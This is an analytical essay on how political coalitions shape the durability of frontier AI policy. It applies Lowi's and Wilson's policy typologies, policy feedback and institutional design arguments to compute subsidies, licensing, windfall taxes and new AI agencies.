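# Political coalitions and the durability of frontier AI policy

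## The four instruments and what it means for a policy to last

Frontier AI policy is the body of laws, executive orders and public programs that governments aim at the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Since 2023 governments have tried or proposed four main kinds of measure: subsidies for computing power, licences, taxes on exceptional profits, and new agencies. Each attracts a coalition, a set of groups that back or oppose the same measure, whether or not they share reasons. A chip maker may want a subsidy for the orders it brings, while a senator may want it to keep ahead of China. Such coalitions shift, and elections replace the people who first pushed a measure through, so the law still operating ten years later can be very different from the one the government passed.

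### Frontier models and the firms behind them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Legislators need a more precise definition, and they have usually based it on the amount of computation used in training. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies.

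A count of operations is easy to check, but it only approximates what a model can do. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models takes a different approach. It requires three agencies to design a classified test of hacking ability and set the level at which a system becomes a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. Such a test tracks the danger more closely, but outsiders cannot see it.

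Few companies can afford to build these models. The main cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the computing power of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, about 17 times what it had two years earlier. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies instead. By a separate Epoch AI count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

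The supply chain narrows further up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the parts in chips from the four leading US designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the processors and packages them with their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory, and in May 2026 all three had effectively sold out. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is an unusually good point for governments to intervene, partly because of this concentration and partly because chips are physical things that officials can find, count and withhold. This concentration also gives a few companies a very large stake in what governments decide.

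The five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to uses such as recommendation feeds and smaller developers' models. A subsidy or tax on compute in general therefore affects a lot of activity unrelated to frontier AI.

### The four instruments

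With a compute subsidy, a government helps pay for the hardware that AI needs or provides it directly. Some subsidies aim to bring chip production home, and others give computing access to researchers outside the big technology companies. CalCompute, a public computing cluster planned in California, is meant to provide that access. Senate Bill 53 creates a consortium to design it and report by January 1, 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

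Under a licensing system, an activity requires the government's consent. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and keeps inspectors on site. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) recounts that Congress created the commission amid growing safety concerns, heightened by accidents such as the 1966 partial meltdown at Fermi Unit 1 in Michigan. For AI, a licence could be required to train a model or to release it. Under de facto licensing, developers need the government's consent in practice to release a model, although no law requires it. The distinction matters for the June 2026 order because its text, as Tech Policy Press reported, rules out mandatory licensing.

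A windfall tax takes a share of profits or wealth far above normal returns. In 1980, as the United States lifted price controls on domestic crude oil, Congress imposed the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, which it repealed in 1988. Despite its name, the tax fell on the gap between a barrel's selling price and a base price fixed by law, not on profits. Anyone who drafts a windfall tax for AI also has to decide what to measure and what level counts as normal. The revenue can go into the general budget or into a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns the government spends on citizens or pays out to them.

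Creating an agency changes the government itself by setting up an office with a staff, a budget and a job to do. Companies may feel no effect until that staff starts work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to National Law Review, its evaluations focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The instruments overlap in practice, because licences and subsidies also need an office to administer them.

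### The legal forms a US measure can take

Any of these instruments can rest on a strong or a weak legal footing, and the footing settles who can take it away.

An executive order, a directive from the president, is the quickest of the four instruments to make because it needs no vote in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), an order cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated, and any later president can repeal it. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that one in 2009. Courts can also strike an order down, and Congress can cancel one that rests on power it delegated to the president.

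An agency rule takes longer to make and longer to remove. The agency, acting under powers granted by statute, must publish a proposal, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days) and review them. It must follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains, so a new administration cannot drop one with a signature. Congress can remove a rule more quickly under a 1996 law described in the service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026). Both houses can pass a resolution of disapproval, and once the president signs the resolution, the rule has no force. Congress can also leave a rule standing and forbid the agency to spend money on it, as the service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* explains.

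A statute is harder to remove because only another statute can repeal it, although courts can strike it down. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, found that Republicans would need seven Democrats to pass a bill overriding state AI laws by the normal route, based on the seats each party held that November. The filibuster also protects existing laws from repeal, but it protects some less than others. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only a simple majority, so Congress can end a windfall tax or a subsidy with fewer votes than it would ordinarily need to end a licensing law.

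States make much of the country's AI law. Their legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). A state legislature can amend, delay or repeal its own laws even when the same party stays in power. Colorado enacted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite doubts, then called a special session in August 2025 to revise it. Lawmakers could not agree on revisions, so they postponed the law's effective date to June 30, 2026.

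Voters in many states can also make law directly through a ballot measure, though there is no national equivalent. States differ in how well they protect these laws from later changes by legislators. California's constitution bars the legislature from changing a statute that voters passed by initiative unless voters approve the change or the initiative allows it. In some other states, legislators can change such a statute like any other.

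### Preemption

Congress can override every kind of state measure, including one that voters passed themselves. This power, called preemption, rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, which Congress states in a statute, from implied preemption. Courts can find preemption implied when federal regulation fills the whole field (as with nuclear safety), when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose.

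Preemption can set a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor bars only weaker state rules. The Clean Water Act sets a floor, and states have used that freedom to adopt stricter water standards, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law nonprofit. Laws that set a floor usually combine a clause that overrides state law with a savings clause that preserves stricter state rules, according to a guide from Duke University (2022). A ceiling bars stricter rules too. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, states may not impose requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that this language preempted California's slaughterhouse rules, even if slaughterhouses could comply with both state and federal requirements.

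When Congress has removed a state law, it has normally put a federal rule in its place, though the replacement can be much weaker. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal act that barred such state requirements and substituted what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a far weaker standard. In 2025 the House passed a moratorium on most state AI regulation with no federal rules to replace it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A federal ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, gives an industry that lost in a state capital a second chance to win, whereas a federal floor leaves the stricter state law in force.

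### Three parts of durability

A measure is durable to the extent that it stays in law, keeps its substance and is still enforced after its first backers lose power. A measure can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so each needs its own evidence.

Legal survival is the easiest to observe, because it depends only on whether the order, rule or statute remains in force. Bush's 1992 order on union notices lasted ten months.

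A policy survives in substance if it still gives the same companies the same duties or the same money. Legislators can strip a law of its substance by amending it, but a law's reach can also change without a vote, as may happen with the compute threshold in California's law. The threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations, so fast growth in compute will push more models above it every year. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers build capable models below the threshold. Sastry and colleagues list such progress among the limits of rules based on compute.

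Enforcement depends on whether officials carry the measure out. In his first week in office, President Obama issued an order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The facility was still open in 2024, when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it. Officials were also slow to carry out part of President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The Justice Department set up the litigation task force the order called for, but around May 2026 the Commerce Department still had not finished a review of state laws that was due within 90 days.

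A policy can survive legally after losing its substance and enforcement. Suppose Congress passes a Frontier Model Licensing Act. Developers need a licence for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a new office of 80 engineers tests each model before approving it. Four years later the other party controls Congress and the White House. Repeal would look reckless and would need 60 senators, so nobody attempts it. Instead, Congress adds a paragraph to a defense bill that raises the threshold a hundredfold and exempts any developer that certifies its own tests. It also cuts the office's budget from $60 million to $5 million. The six remaining employees approve the few applications they still receive without testing the models. Ten years on, the act is still law, so anyone who judged durability by counting repeals would consider it a success. But it has lost its substance, because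 hardly any developer needs a licence, and its enforcement, because nobody tests the models that still require one.

Durability is also separate from merit. Bullock warns that premature regulation of a new technology can lock in bad rules, and a bad rule that lasts does more harm than one that lapses. A measure's durability is untested while its backers still hold power, however secure it looks.

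Views differ on what makes a frontier AI measure last after its first backers lose power. One view, which draws on the political scientist Theodore Lowi, is that the type of policy decides, because handing out benefits, constraining conduct, shifting wealth and reorganizing government each create a different kind of politics. Another is that design matters most, because a well-designed measure creates groups with a reason to defend it. A third is that the outcome depends on whether industry money or public opposition wins, and that type and design matter much less.

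## The view that the type of policy decides the politics

Theodore Lowi's *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice* (1972) claims that "policies determine politics", whereas political scientists usually study parties, lobbies and presidents to explain why governments adopt the policies they do. If he was right, a compute subsidy and a licensing law will attract different supporters and opponents, whoever is president.

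### Lowi's four types

Lowi had first made the argument eight years earlier, in three steps that Kellow (2015) quotes in *From Policy Typologies to Policy Feedback*. People's relationships depend on what they hope to get from one another. In politics, what they can hope for depends on what government does. So each type of policy is likely to produce its own kind of political relationship. When Congress hands out harbor projects, a member who wants one for her district has good reason to vote for other members' projects. When it writes rules for labor disputes, an employer's gain is a union's loss, and the two sides have to bargain.

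Lowi sorted policies by how they coerce, because he thought coercion the most important political fact about government. He asked whether the coercion in a statute is immediate or remote. It is remote if the statute carries no penalty, or if its cost disappears into general taxation. He also asked whether the statute works on a particular person's conduct or on the conditions in which everyone acts. A ban on fraudulent advertising touches nobody until a particular advertiser cheats. A small change in the Federal Reserve's interest rate can alter what people invest, although no official knows that they exist. The two questions yield four types:

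- Distributive policy hands out benefits case by case, with remote coercion. Lowi's examples include tariffs, subsidies and the land grants of the nineteenth century.
- Regulatory policy constrains individual conduct directly, as with rules against unfair competition.
- Redistributive policy coerces immediately but works on whole classes of people, as a progressive income tax does.
- Constituent policy changes the government itself, for instance by redrawing electoral districts or setting up an agency.

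The four AI instruments fit these types almost one to one. A compute subsidy is distributive, a licence is regulatory, a windfall tax is redistributive and a new agency is constituent.

Lowi expected a lobby made up of the same companies and people to behave differently depending on the type of policy. Kellow quotes a passage from Lowi in which the big business associations meet on Monday and agree about income tax and the welfare state. On Tuesday they discuss regulation and break up into trade groups with separate interests. On Wednesday they discuss subsidies, and the trade groups split again until they hardly exist as groups.

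President Franklin Roosevelt's first term allows a similar comparison with real legislation. In 1933 Congress quickly passed his measures on gold, currency and banking, which Lowi classed as redistributive. That same year it rewrote his Securities Act, a regulatory bill, and it later rewrote his bill on companies that owned utilities. The Wagner Act, which protected union organizing, originated in Congress, and Roosevelt supported it only at the last moment. Anyone who attributes his early victories to the economic emergency has to explain why Congress rewrote the securities bill during the same emergency.

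Lowi then coded 17 published case studies of US legislation with a few adjectives each. Single firms or districts traded favors in all four distributive cases, trade associations bargained in all six regulatory cases, and the sides divided by ideology in all seven redistributive cases. Such a neat result calls for some caution because Lowi chose both the categories and the adjectives. He mentioned 18 further cases with much the same pattern and "a few surprise exceptions".

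His count of amendments to 62 bills is less open to interpretation. The House added at least two significant amendments over the sponsor's objection to 67 percent of the regulatory bills, 24 percent of the redistributive bills and none of the distributive ones. Committees tend to settle distributive bills before they reach the floor, whereas members fight over regulatory bills there.

Lowi's favorite evidence was the tariff. In 1930 Congress gave protection to almost any industry that asked, so few had a reason to oppose the bill. Supporters of freer trade kept losing until 1962, when they won the Trade Expansion Act. According to Lowi (1964), in *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory*, the number of industries wanting protection had not fallen much in between, and most of the South had even deserted the free-trade side. He attributes the win to a change in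 the policy itself, from a set of separate favors to a general rule. President Kennedy had also made concessions to the textile industry, but by Lowi's reckoning they probably won over only Georgia. Of the 44 Democrats who voted against Kennedy on the crucial House motion, 37 were Southerners, mainly from textile and oil states.

### Who gains, who pays and who organizes

James Q. Wilson, another American political scientist, accepted that the substance of a policy shapes its politics but thought Lowi's categories were too hard to tell apart. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, describes Wilson's alternative, which classifies a policy by who bears its costs and who gets its benefits. Costs and benefits can each be concentrated on a few or spread over many, which gives four combinations. Wilson named the politics of each combination in a 1980 book on regulation.

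Client politics arises when a policy benefits a few people at the expense of many. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton University teaching text on interest groups, gives the example of US support for sugar prices. The growers organize because a handful of them receive large sums, while each shopper loses too little to notice. Wilson expected the beneficiaries of such policies to avoid publicity, because it might lead the people who lose out to organize.

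Entrepreneurial politics is the reverse, with concentrated costs and dispersed benefits. Somebody has to rouse an unorganized public, often after a scandal or a disaster. US car makers opposed the safety laws of the 1960s and lost. Wilson noticed that the promoters of such laws have little reason to compromise, because compromise would weaken the moral appeal that brings in supporters.

When costs and benefits are both concentrated, the result is interest-group politics, as when unions and employers fight over labor law. Neither side can win for good, so each keeps trying to renegotiate. When costs and benefits are both dispersed, no group has much reason to fight, and the outcome depends on what most people think government should do. Wilson called this majoritarian politics. Princeton University's text suggests that the creation of Social Security in 1935 came close to this type.

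The economist Mancur Olson explained why concentration matters in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). His main question, as Giberson (2010) points out, was how groups get members to pay for lobbying at all. If the campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who gave nothing, so a member of a large group has good reason to let others pay. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying the full cost of lobbying.

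Suppose Congress gives five AI firms a tax break worth $10 billion a year, and 160 million taxpayers share the cost equally. Each firm gains $2 billion a year, and each taxpayer loses $62.50. A firm that spends $50 million lobbying to keep the break for another year comes out ahead if its money raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points, even if the other four firms contribute nothing. A taxpayer who gives $10 to a campaign for repeal comes out ahead only if the $10 raises the chance of repeal by more than 16 percentage points, which no $10 gift can do. Yet $1 from every taxpayer would raise $160 million, more than three times the firm's budget. In practice, high earners pay a larger share of taxes, so most people would lose less than $62.50 and have even less reason to act.

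People can fail to organize even when organizing would benefit them. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) model two poor citizens who face a wealthy opponent, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the lobbying. If victory is worth $100 to each citizen and lobbying costs each $60, a citizen who lobbies alone has an even chance of winning, worth $50, and loses money on average. If both lobby, they win two times in three, which is worth about $67 to each, more than the $60 cost. They still do not lobby, because each considers only their own cost and benefit.

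The same imbalance works against rules that put heavy costs on a few. *Special Interest Politics*, a section of an OpenStax economics textbook, gives the example of a pollution rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and brings every American an average benefit of $10. The public gains $3.4 billion and the companies lose $80 million, but the companies will lobby much harder. An AI licence that costs a few developers a great deal and makes everyone slightly safer would face the same problem.

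### From conflict to survival

Lowi and Wilson were explaining conflict, and neither offered a theory of how long a measure lasts. Kellow notes that Lowi concentrated on the politics of adopting a policy, and Wilson's cases concerned how regulation begins and how agencies then behave. Any prediction about survival is therefore an inference from their work.

One way to predict whether a policy will last is to treat its repeal as a new proposal and ask who would gain and lose. Repealing the tax break above would cost five firms $2 billion each and give each taxpayer $62.50. This is entrepreneurial politics, in which the opponents are organized and the supporters are not, so the tax break should last. Repealing a licence would free a few developers from a large cost and take a small protection from everybody else. This is client politics, and the developers can quietly pursue repeal for years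 after the public has lost interest. The same reasoning gives the following predictions for all four instruments.

| Instrument | Type (Lowi) and politics (Wilson) | Supporters | Opponents | Visibility of the fight | Likely survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute subsidy | Distributive; client | Chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers, legislators whose districts get the money | Taxpayers, mostly unorganized | Low | High, because repeal would hurt a few firms badly |
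| Licence | Regulatory; entrepreneurial | Safety groups, worried voters | Developers that bear the cost | High at passage, low afterwards | Weak in substance and enforcement, even if the law stays |
| Windfall tax | Redistributive; entrepreneurial | Unions, parties of the left, voters who expect a share | Taxed firms and national business associations | Very high, along party lines | Low, unless an organized group receives the money |
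| New agency | Constituent; majoritarian | Party leaders, officials, experts | Few at first | Low | The office lasts; its budget and powers are exposed |

The licence row depends on what happens after a law passes. Kellow draws on the political scientist Murray Edelman, who described how passing a law reassures its public supporters. They then disperse, while organized groups go on lobbying as officials write the detailed rules. Lowi thought vague laws were especially open to this, because a very broad grant of power to an agency can lead over time to "an all too stable and private politics". A licensing act that left every standard to a new office could stay on the books and come to suit the companies it was supposed to control.

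Lowi's and Wilson's theories suggest different answers about how long a windfall tax would last. In Wilson's, a tax on five firms is a concentrated cost, so the firms should weaken it over time. In Lowi's, redistributive conflicts have broad and very stable sides, so a tax that half the country permanently supported might last. One of Lowi's 17 cases, the excess profits tax of 1950, is close to a windfall tax. He coded its politics as ideological, with national associations as the main players and a contentious debate in Congress. That fits the table's prediction of a loud fight, but it doesn't show how long such a tax would last.

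The agency row has the least evidence behind it, because Lowi left constituent policy out of his 17 cases on the grounds that it would complicate a first effort too much. His one New Deal example of constituent policy is a 1933 bill that cut government salaries and veterans' compensation, which Roosevelt got through only with strict party discipline. If agencies do depend on parties, a new office should be safest while the party that created it is strong.

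The subsidy row assumes a few large recipients. California's planned CalCompute cluster is also a compute subsidy, but its users would be researchers, each with a small stake. By Olson's reasoning, they would organize much less readily than five firms would, so it should be easier to withhold CalCompute's funding.

According to Gustavsson's summary, Wilson also thought that people soon take most new government powers for granted and stop arguing about whether government should have them. If he was right, every estimate in the last column should be higher, because a licence that reached that point would face fights over its details but few attempts to abolish it.

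### Objections and replies

Many policies fit more than one type. Greenberg, Miller and colleagues (1977), in *Developing Public Policy Theory*, tried to test Lowi's hypotheses on dozens of published cases but could not decide how to classify the cases. For example, the Chicago Transit Authority asked the state of Illinois for a subsidy, which is distributive, but the proposal failed largely because of a dispute over who would pay, which is regulatory or redistributive. Wilson made the same point about urban renewal, which regulates land, redistributes housing and gives contracts to builders. *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice* suggests one reply, which is to classify the statute and leave aside the wider program. Gustavsson replies that every policy mixes the types to some degree and that better definitions are possible.

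Sorting an AI law provision by provision would often work. Lowi observed that even a vague rule, such as a mild ban on discrimination attached to an education subsidy, starts to turn a distributive policy into a regulatory one. Suppose Congress gave developers cheap compute on condition that they submit their models for testing. The subsidy would attract clients and the condition would attract opponents, quite possibly the same firms. Lowi's scheme identifies both pressures but has no rule for weighing them against each other, so it cannot predict whether the firms would defend or attack the law as a whole.

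A harder objection is that people respond to the type of policy they perceive, and they can perceive the same policy differently. Greenberg and colleagues describe the battle over Medicare, the US health insurance program for the elderly. Medicare taxed workers to pay for old people's care, which looks redistributive. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, campaigned against it as government control of medicine, and some people came to see it that way. Greenberg and colleagues could find no objective way to choose between the two perceptions, and concluded that nobody could test Lowi's theory as it stood.

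Lowi had partly conceded the point in 1964, when he wrote that expectations about a policy's effects shape the conflict more than the effects themselves do, and that opponents and supporters both try to present an issue as redistributive to draw in more people. Kellow does not think this damages the theory, since people choose how to frame a policy and the frame then shapes the politics. But this reply concedes much of the theory, because if a campaign can change a policy's type, which side campaigns better matters at least as much as the statute. Opponents can describe a compute subsidy as a gift to billionaires, and voters who accept that description will not behave like the indifferent taxpayers in the $62.50 example.

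Princeton University's text applies the objection to Wilson as well. Politics helps to decide who bears the costs of a policy, so the costs alone cannot explain the politics. In 1986 US tax reformers closed dozens of loopholes at once and used the money to lower tax rates. Firms that had used the loopholes lost, but well-off taxpayers had a definite gain. Closing a single loophole would have been entrepreneurial politics, but the package turned the fight into interest-group politics, and the reformers won. A drafter can try to move a measure from one cell of Wilson's grid to another, so its type depends partly on its design.

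A policy's type also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Gustavsson describes a Swedish proposal to tax a fairly high income bracket at 60 percent instead of 65. A 60 percent rate takes from a few for the benefit of many when compared with no tax, but it benefits those few when compared with the existing rate, which is how the people arguing about the proposal saw it. An AI tax would change type in the same way once it had been in force for a few years. This means that no measure has one permanent type, and it supports treating repeal as a separate proposal.

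Regulation can also protect the firms it regulates. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists want laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers want the same laws because they sell liquor illegally and the laws close their competitors. Yandle argued that industries often ask for costly rules for the bootlegger's reason, to limit competition. Once both groups have done the political work of getting a rule, reform is difficult.

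Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* stated explicitly that durable social regulation develops when both groups demand it. The Baptists make the public argument for a rule and monitor its enforcement, and the bootleggers provide the money. Whether the bootleggers join depends on the details of the rule. When the US government closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the spotted owl, lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, and its earnings for one quarter rose 81 percent from a year earlier.

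An AI licence could work the same way. Suppose the tests and legal work cost $30 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.3 percent of that revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million could not afford them. The large developer might complain about the licence in public and still prefer it to the competition it would face without one. If the law exempted models already on the market, the established firms would have a further reason to keep it. Repeal would then hurt a few firms badly, and the licence would move from the weak row of the table to the strong one.

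Defenders of the type view can accept all this, since Wilson's grid already treats a licence that enriches its holders as client politics. Lowi's category does not distinguish such a licence from one that only burdens its holders. Wilson's version is therefore better suited to a question about survival, though applying it requires knowing which firms a rule helps, and those firms have a strong incentive to hide this. Yandle also warns that such alliances break when technology changes. A regulated monopoly suited the telephone company AT&T until microwave and satellite links created better business that the rules barred it from entering. AI changes much faster than telephones did, so a developer's interest in a licence may not last long either.

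Kellow's own objection is that setting up a new agency is a different sort of act from regulating or subsidizing, because the agency may go on to do either. *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'* adds that older agencies always seem to administer several types of policy at once. An AI office that tests models this year might hand out computing grants the next. I find no good reply in Lowi's texts, and the table's last row is better read as a prediction about an office that has few duties so far.

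### Findings that would count against the view

A fair test would need people to assign each statute a type when it passed, before they knew the outcome. They would read the statute, list who stood to gain and lose, and record a prediction. Otherwise, anyone could defend the theory by finding a firm that had profited from a surviving licence, and there is nearly always such a firm.

The view would be doubtful if measures of the same type differed in survival as much as measures of different types, or if the gap between types vanished after accounting for the strength of each side's campaign. Some individual outcomes would also be hard to explain on this view. For example, Congress might repeal a subsidy that gave billions to a few firms although nobody had organized against it. A licence might keep its full force through a change of government although every large developer opposed it and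 none gained from it. A windfall tax might also survive a change of government at full force although its revenue went into the general budget, where no particular group would miss it.

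## The view that design decides what lasts

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and closed dozens of tax loopholes in 1986. Airline deregulation lasted, but many of the loopholes came back. The type of policy alone doesn't explain the difference, because both laws took privileges away from well-organized companies for the benefit of a public that paid little attention. People who think design decides what lasts look for the explanation in how Congress built the laws: who came to depend on them, and what opponents had to do to repeal or weaken them.

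### From enactment to organized defense

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who studied the tariff, wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". Political scientists now call this process policy feedback, in which an existing policy creates or weakens the groups that later defend or attack it. Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) argues that policies do this by giving people resources and incentives to act politically and by shaping how they understand their own interests.

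Social Security, the US public pension, shows the steps. Congress enacted it in 1935 and began collecting the payroll tax in 1937, but retirees were to receive nothing until 1942. A rival program of aid to the elderly poor paid benefits immediately and was winning more support. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) describes how Congress repaired the design in 1939. It made pensions more generous, extended coverage to surviving dependents and moved the first payments up to 1940, which gave the program beneficiaries two years earlier than planned.

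Next, people arranged their lives around the pension system. Today's workers pay for today's pensions and expect the next generation to do the same for them. If pensions cost 10 percent of wages, a worker during a switch to private accounts would pay 10 percent for the older generation and might have to save another 10 percent for their own old age. Pierson argues that this double payment made any major privatization unthinkable under President Reagan. In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments had alternated through the 1960s and 1970s, and no comparable earnings-related scheme had matured, so far fewer people depended on one. This is partly why Margaret Thatcher's government, which had similar aims to Reagan's, was able to move much of the provision to the private sector.

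Organized defense came last. The American Association of Retired Persons (AARP) sold health insurance to older people before Medicare existed and has since sold policies that cover what Medicare leaves out. The insurance gave people a reason to join even if they didn't care about lobbying, which largely solved Olson's problem of getting members to pay for it.

Small differences in policy design can change who organizes. In the 1930s Sweden and the United States both tried to raise farm incomes. Sweden supported crop prices without limiting production. This appealed to small farmers, who allied with urban workers. The New Deal's farm programs instead activated richer farmers, whose organization, the American Farm Bureau Federation, often worked with conservatives in Congress against urban liberals. Pierson also reports Bo Rothstein's finding that where unions ran unemployment insurance funds,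 their membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level than elsewhere.

Pierson uses the work of the economist Brian Arthur to explain why some policies become hard to reverse. Arthur had identified four conditions under which an early technology can keep its lead over better ones: large set-up costs, skills that improve with use, advantages from doing what others do, and a general expectation that the choice will last. An AI testing rule could meet all four. Developers would have built test facilities and trained people to run them, customers would ask every supplier for the same certificate, and nobody would plan for the rule to disappear.

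Pierson acknowledged a weakness in the evidence for feedback. Examples are easy to find, but he could not say how common such effects are or when to expect them. Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer made the same complaint and cited Andrea Campbell's criticism that researchers tend to study cases in which feedback appeared.

### Why airline deregulation held and tax reform eroded

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) avoids part of this problem by comparing successes and failures. It follows reforms in several fields, from farm subsidies to emissions trading, after Congress passed them. Patashnik argues that the reforms that last destroy the existing policy subsystem, roughly the agencies, committees and lobbies that ran the old policy together.

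The airline law included a sunset clause that abolished, on a fixed date, the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected airlines from competition. After that, an airline that wanted its protection back had no agency to petition. Meanwhile, carriers changed their management and business strategies. Those that could not adapt merged or went under, which removed some of the companies with the most to gain from a return to the old rules.

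The 1986 tax law did not change the procedure for passing tax bills or set new limits on campaign money. A company that had lost a tax break could go back to Congress the following year and ask for it to be restored. George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the law passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes as president. Thorndike (2011) concluded that the act changed tax policy profoundly but did not change tax politics. Mehrotra and Bayer wrote in a law review that the act had "unraveled", but added that later Congresses had not completely overturned its reforms.

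Some of the difference in durability comes from the subject matter. Congress could abolish an aviation board, but it writes tax law itself, and its members gain from handing out tax breaks. Patashnik and Zelizer suggest that new budget institutions might have protected the tax reform, but Congress would have had to restrain itself. Better drafting might therefore have slowed the erosion without stopping it.

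The government's purchasing reforms of the 1990s fall between these two cases. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) reports Patashnik's view that career officials came to support the reforms, technology companies new to government work had a reason to defend them, and one forum where losing bidders could protest disappeared. But Patashnik also noted that the old interest groups and Congress's incentives remained, and he regretted that the changes had not bankrupted the lawyers who handled bid protests.

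Poor design can also ruin a subsidy, even though subsidies looked safest when instruments were judged by type. Model Cities, a 1960s program, was meant to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities. By the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible and the total funding had not grown. No city received enough money to make the program worth fighting for, and within a few years it was merged into another funding stream. A compute subsidy spread over every state to win votes would run the same risk.

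### Insulation, and the opponents' share in the drafting

A policy without grateful beneficiaries can still last if its opponents find it hard to interfere with. The political scientist Terry Moe's 1989 essay explains why an agency's creators protect it in this way, and why they seldom do it well. Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the essay, quotes his thesis that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

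Moe argues that the winners of a legislative fight know they may lose the next election, so they try to limit later politicians' influence over the agency they create. They also write detailed mandates that restrict the agency's discretion, and they prefer career professionals to political appointees. Some of these choices make the agency slower and more rigid, which its creators accept in exchange for protecting it from their opponents.

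The losing side also helps with the drafting, because the winners usually need to compromise. It asks for hearings, rights of appeal, formal assessments of each decision's effects and more political control over appointments. These are easy to defend in public, and each gives opponents a way to delay the agency or influence it later. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, unions secured cumbersome ways to force the agency to act, and business got a fragmented structure. Presidents then add their own layer of structure because they want control. Moe argues more broadly in *Power and Political Institutions* that the stronger side in a political fight can set up institutions that benefit it at other people's expense.

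Opponents can attack a policy most easily through its funding. Congress renews most agencies' budgets every year, so opponents can underfund an office without voting on the law behind it. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened financial regulation, Republicans in Congress refused to raise several regulators' budgets significantly, even though the act had given those regulators much more to do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the same act created, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead. Congress can still reduce the amount, as it did in 2025, but it has to do so openly, by statute.

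A fixed term is meant to let an official outlast the president who appointed them, but it gives little security without protection from dismissal. The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a five-year term, for example, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president may dismiss the director at will.

Sunset clauses can help or harm a reform. The airline law helped its reform by using one to end the old agency. A sunset clause in the new measure itself can do harm, because supporters have to assemble a majority again to renew it. In the US Senate, that usually means finding 60 votes to keep a law that opponents would otherwise have needed 60 votes to repeal. Still, an expiry date is desirable for some powers. A 2026 article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes that emergency orders against AI models expire after thirty days unless officials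 renew them with new evidence.

The same article warns that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made" and recommends a statute that would bind the next administration too. The reversal can be partial, as it was for federal rules on agencies' own use of AI. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces these rules from December 2020, when the government required agencies to keep inventories of the AI they used. A 2024 memorandum added notice to the people affected, a chance to opt out, human review and a right of appeal. The April 2025 replacement dropped notice and opt-out but kept the inventories, human oversight and appeal.

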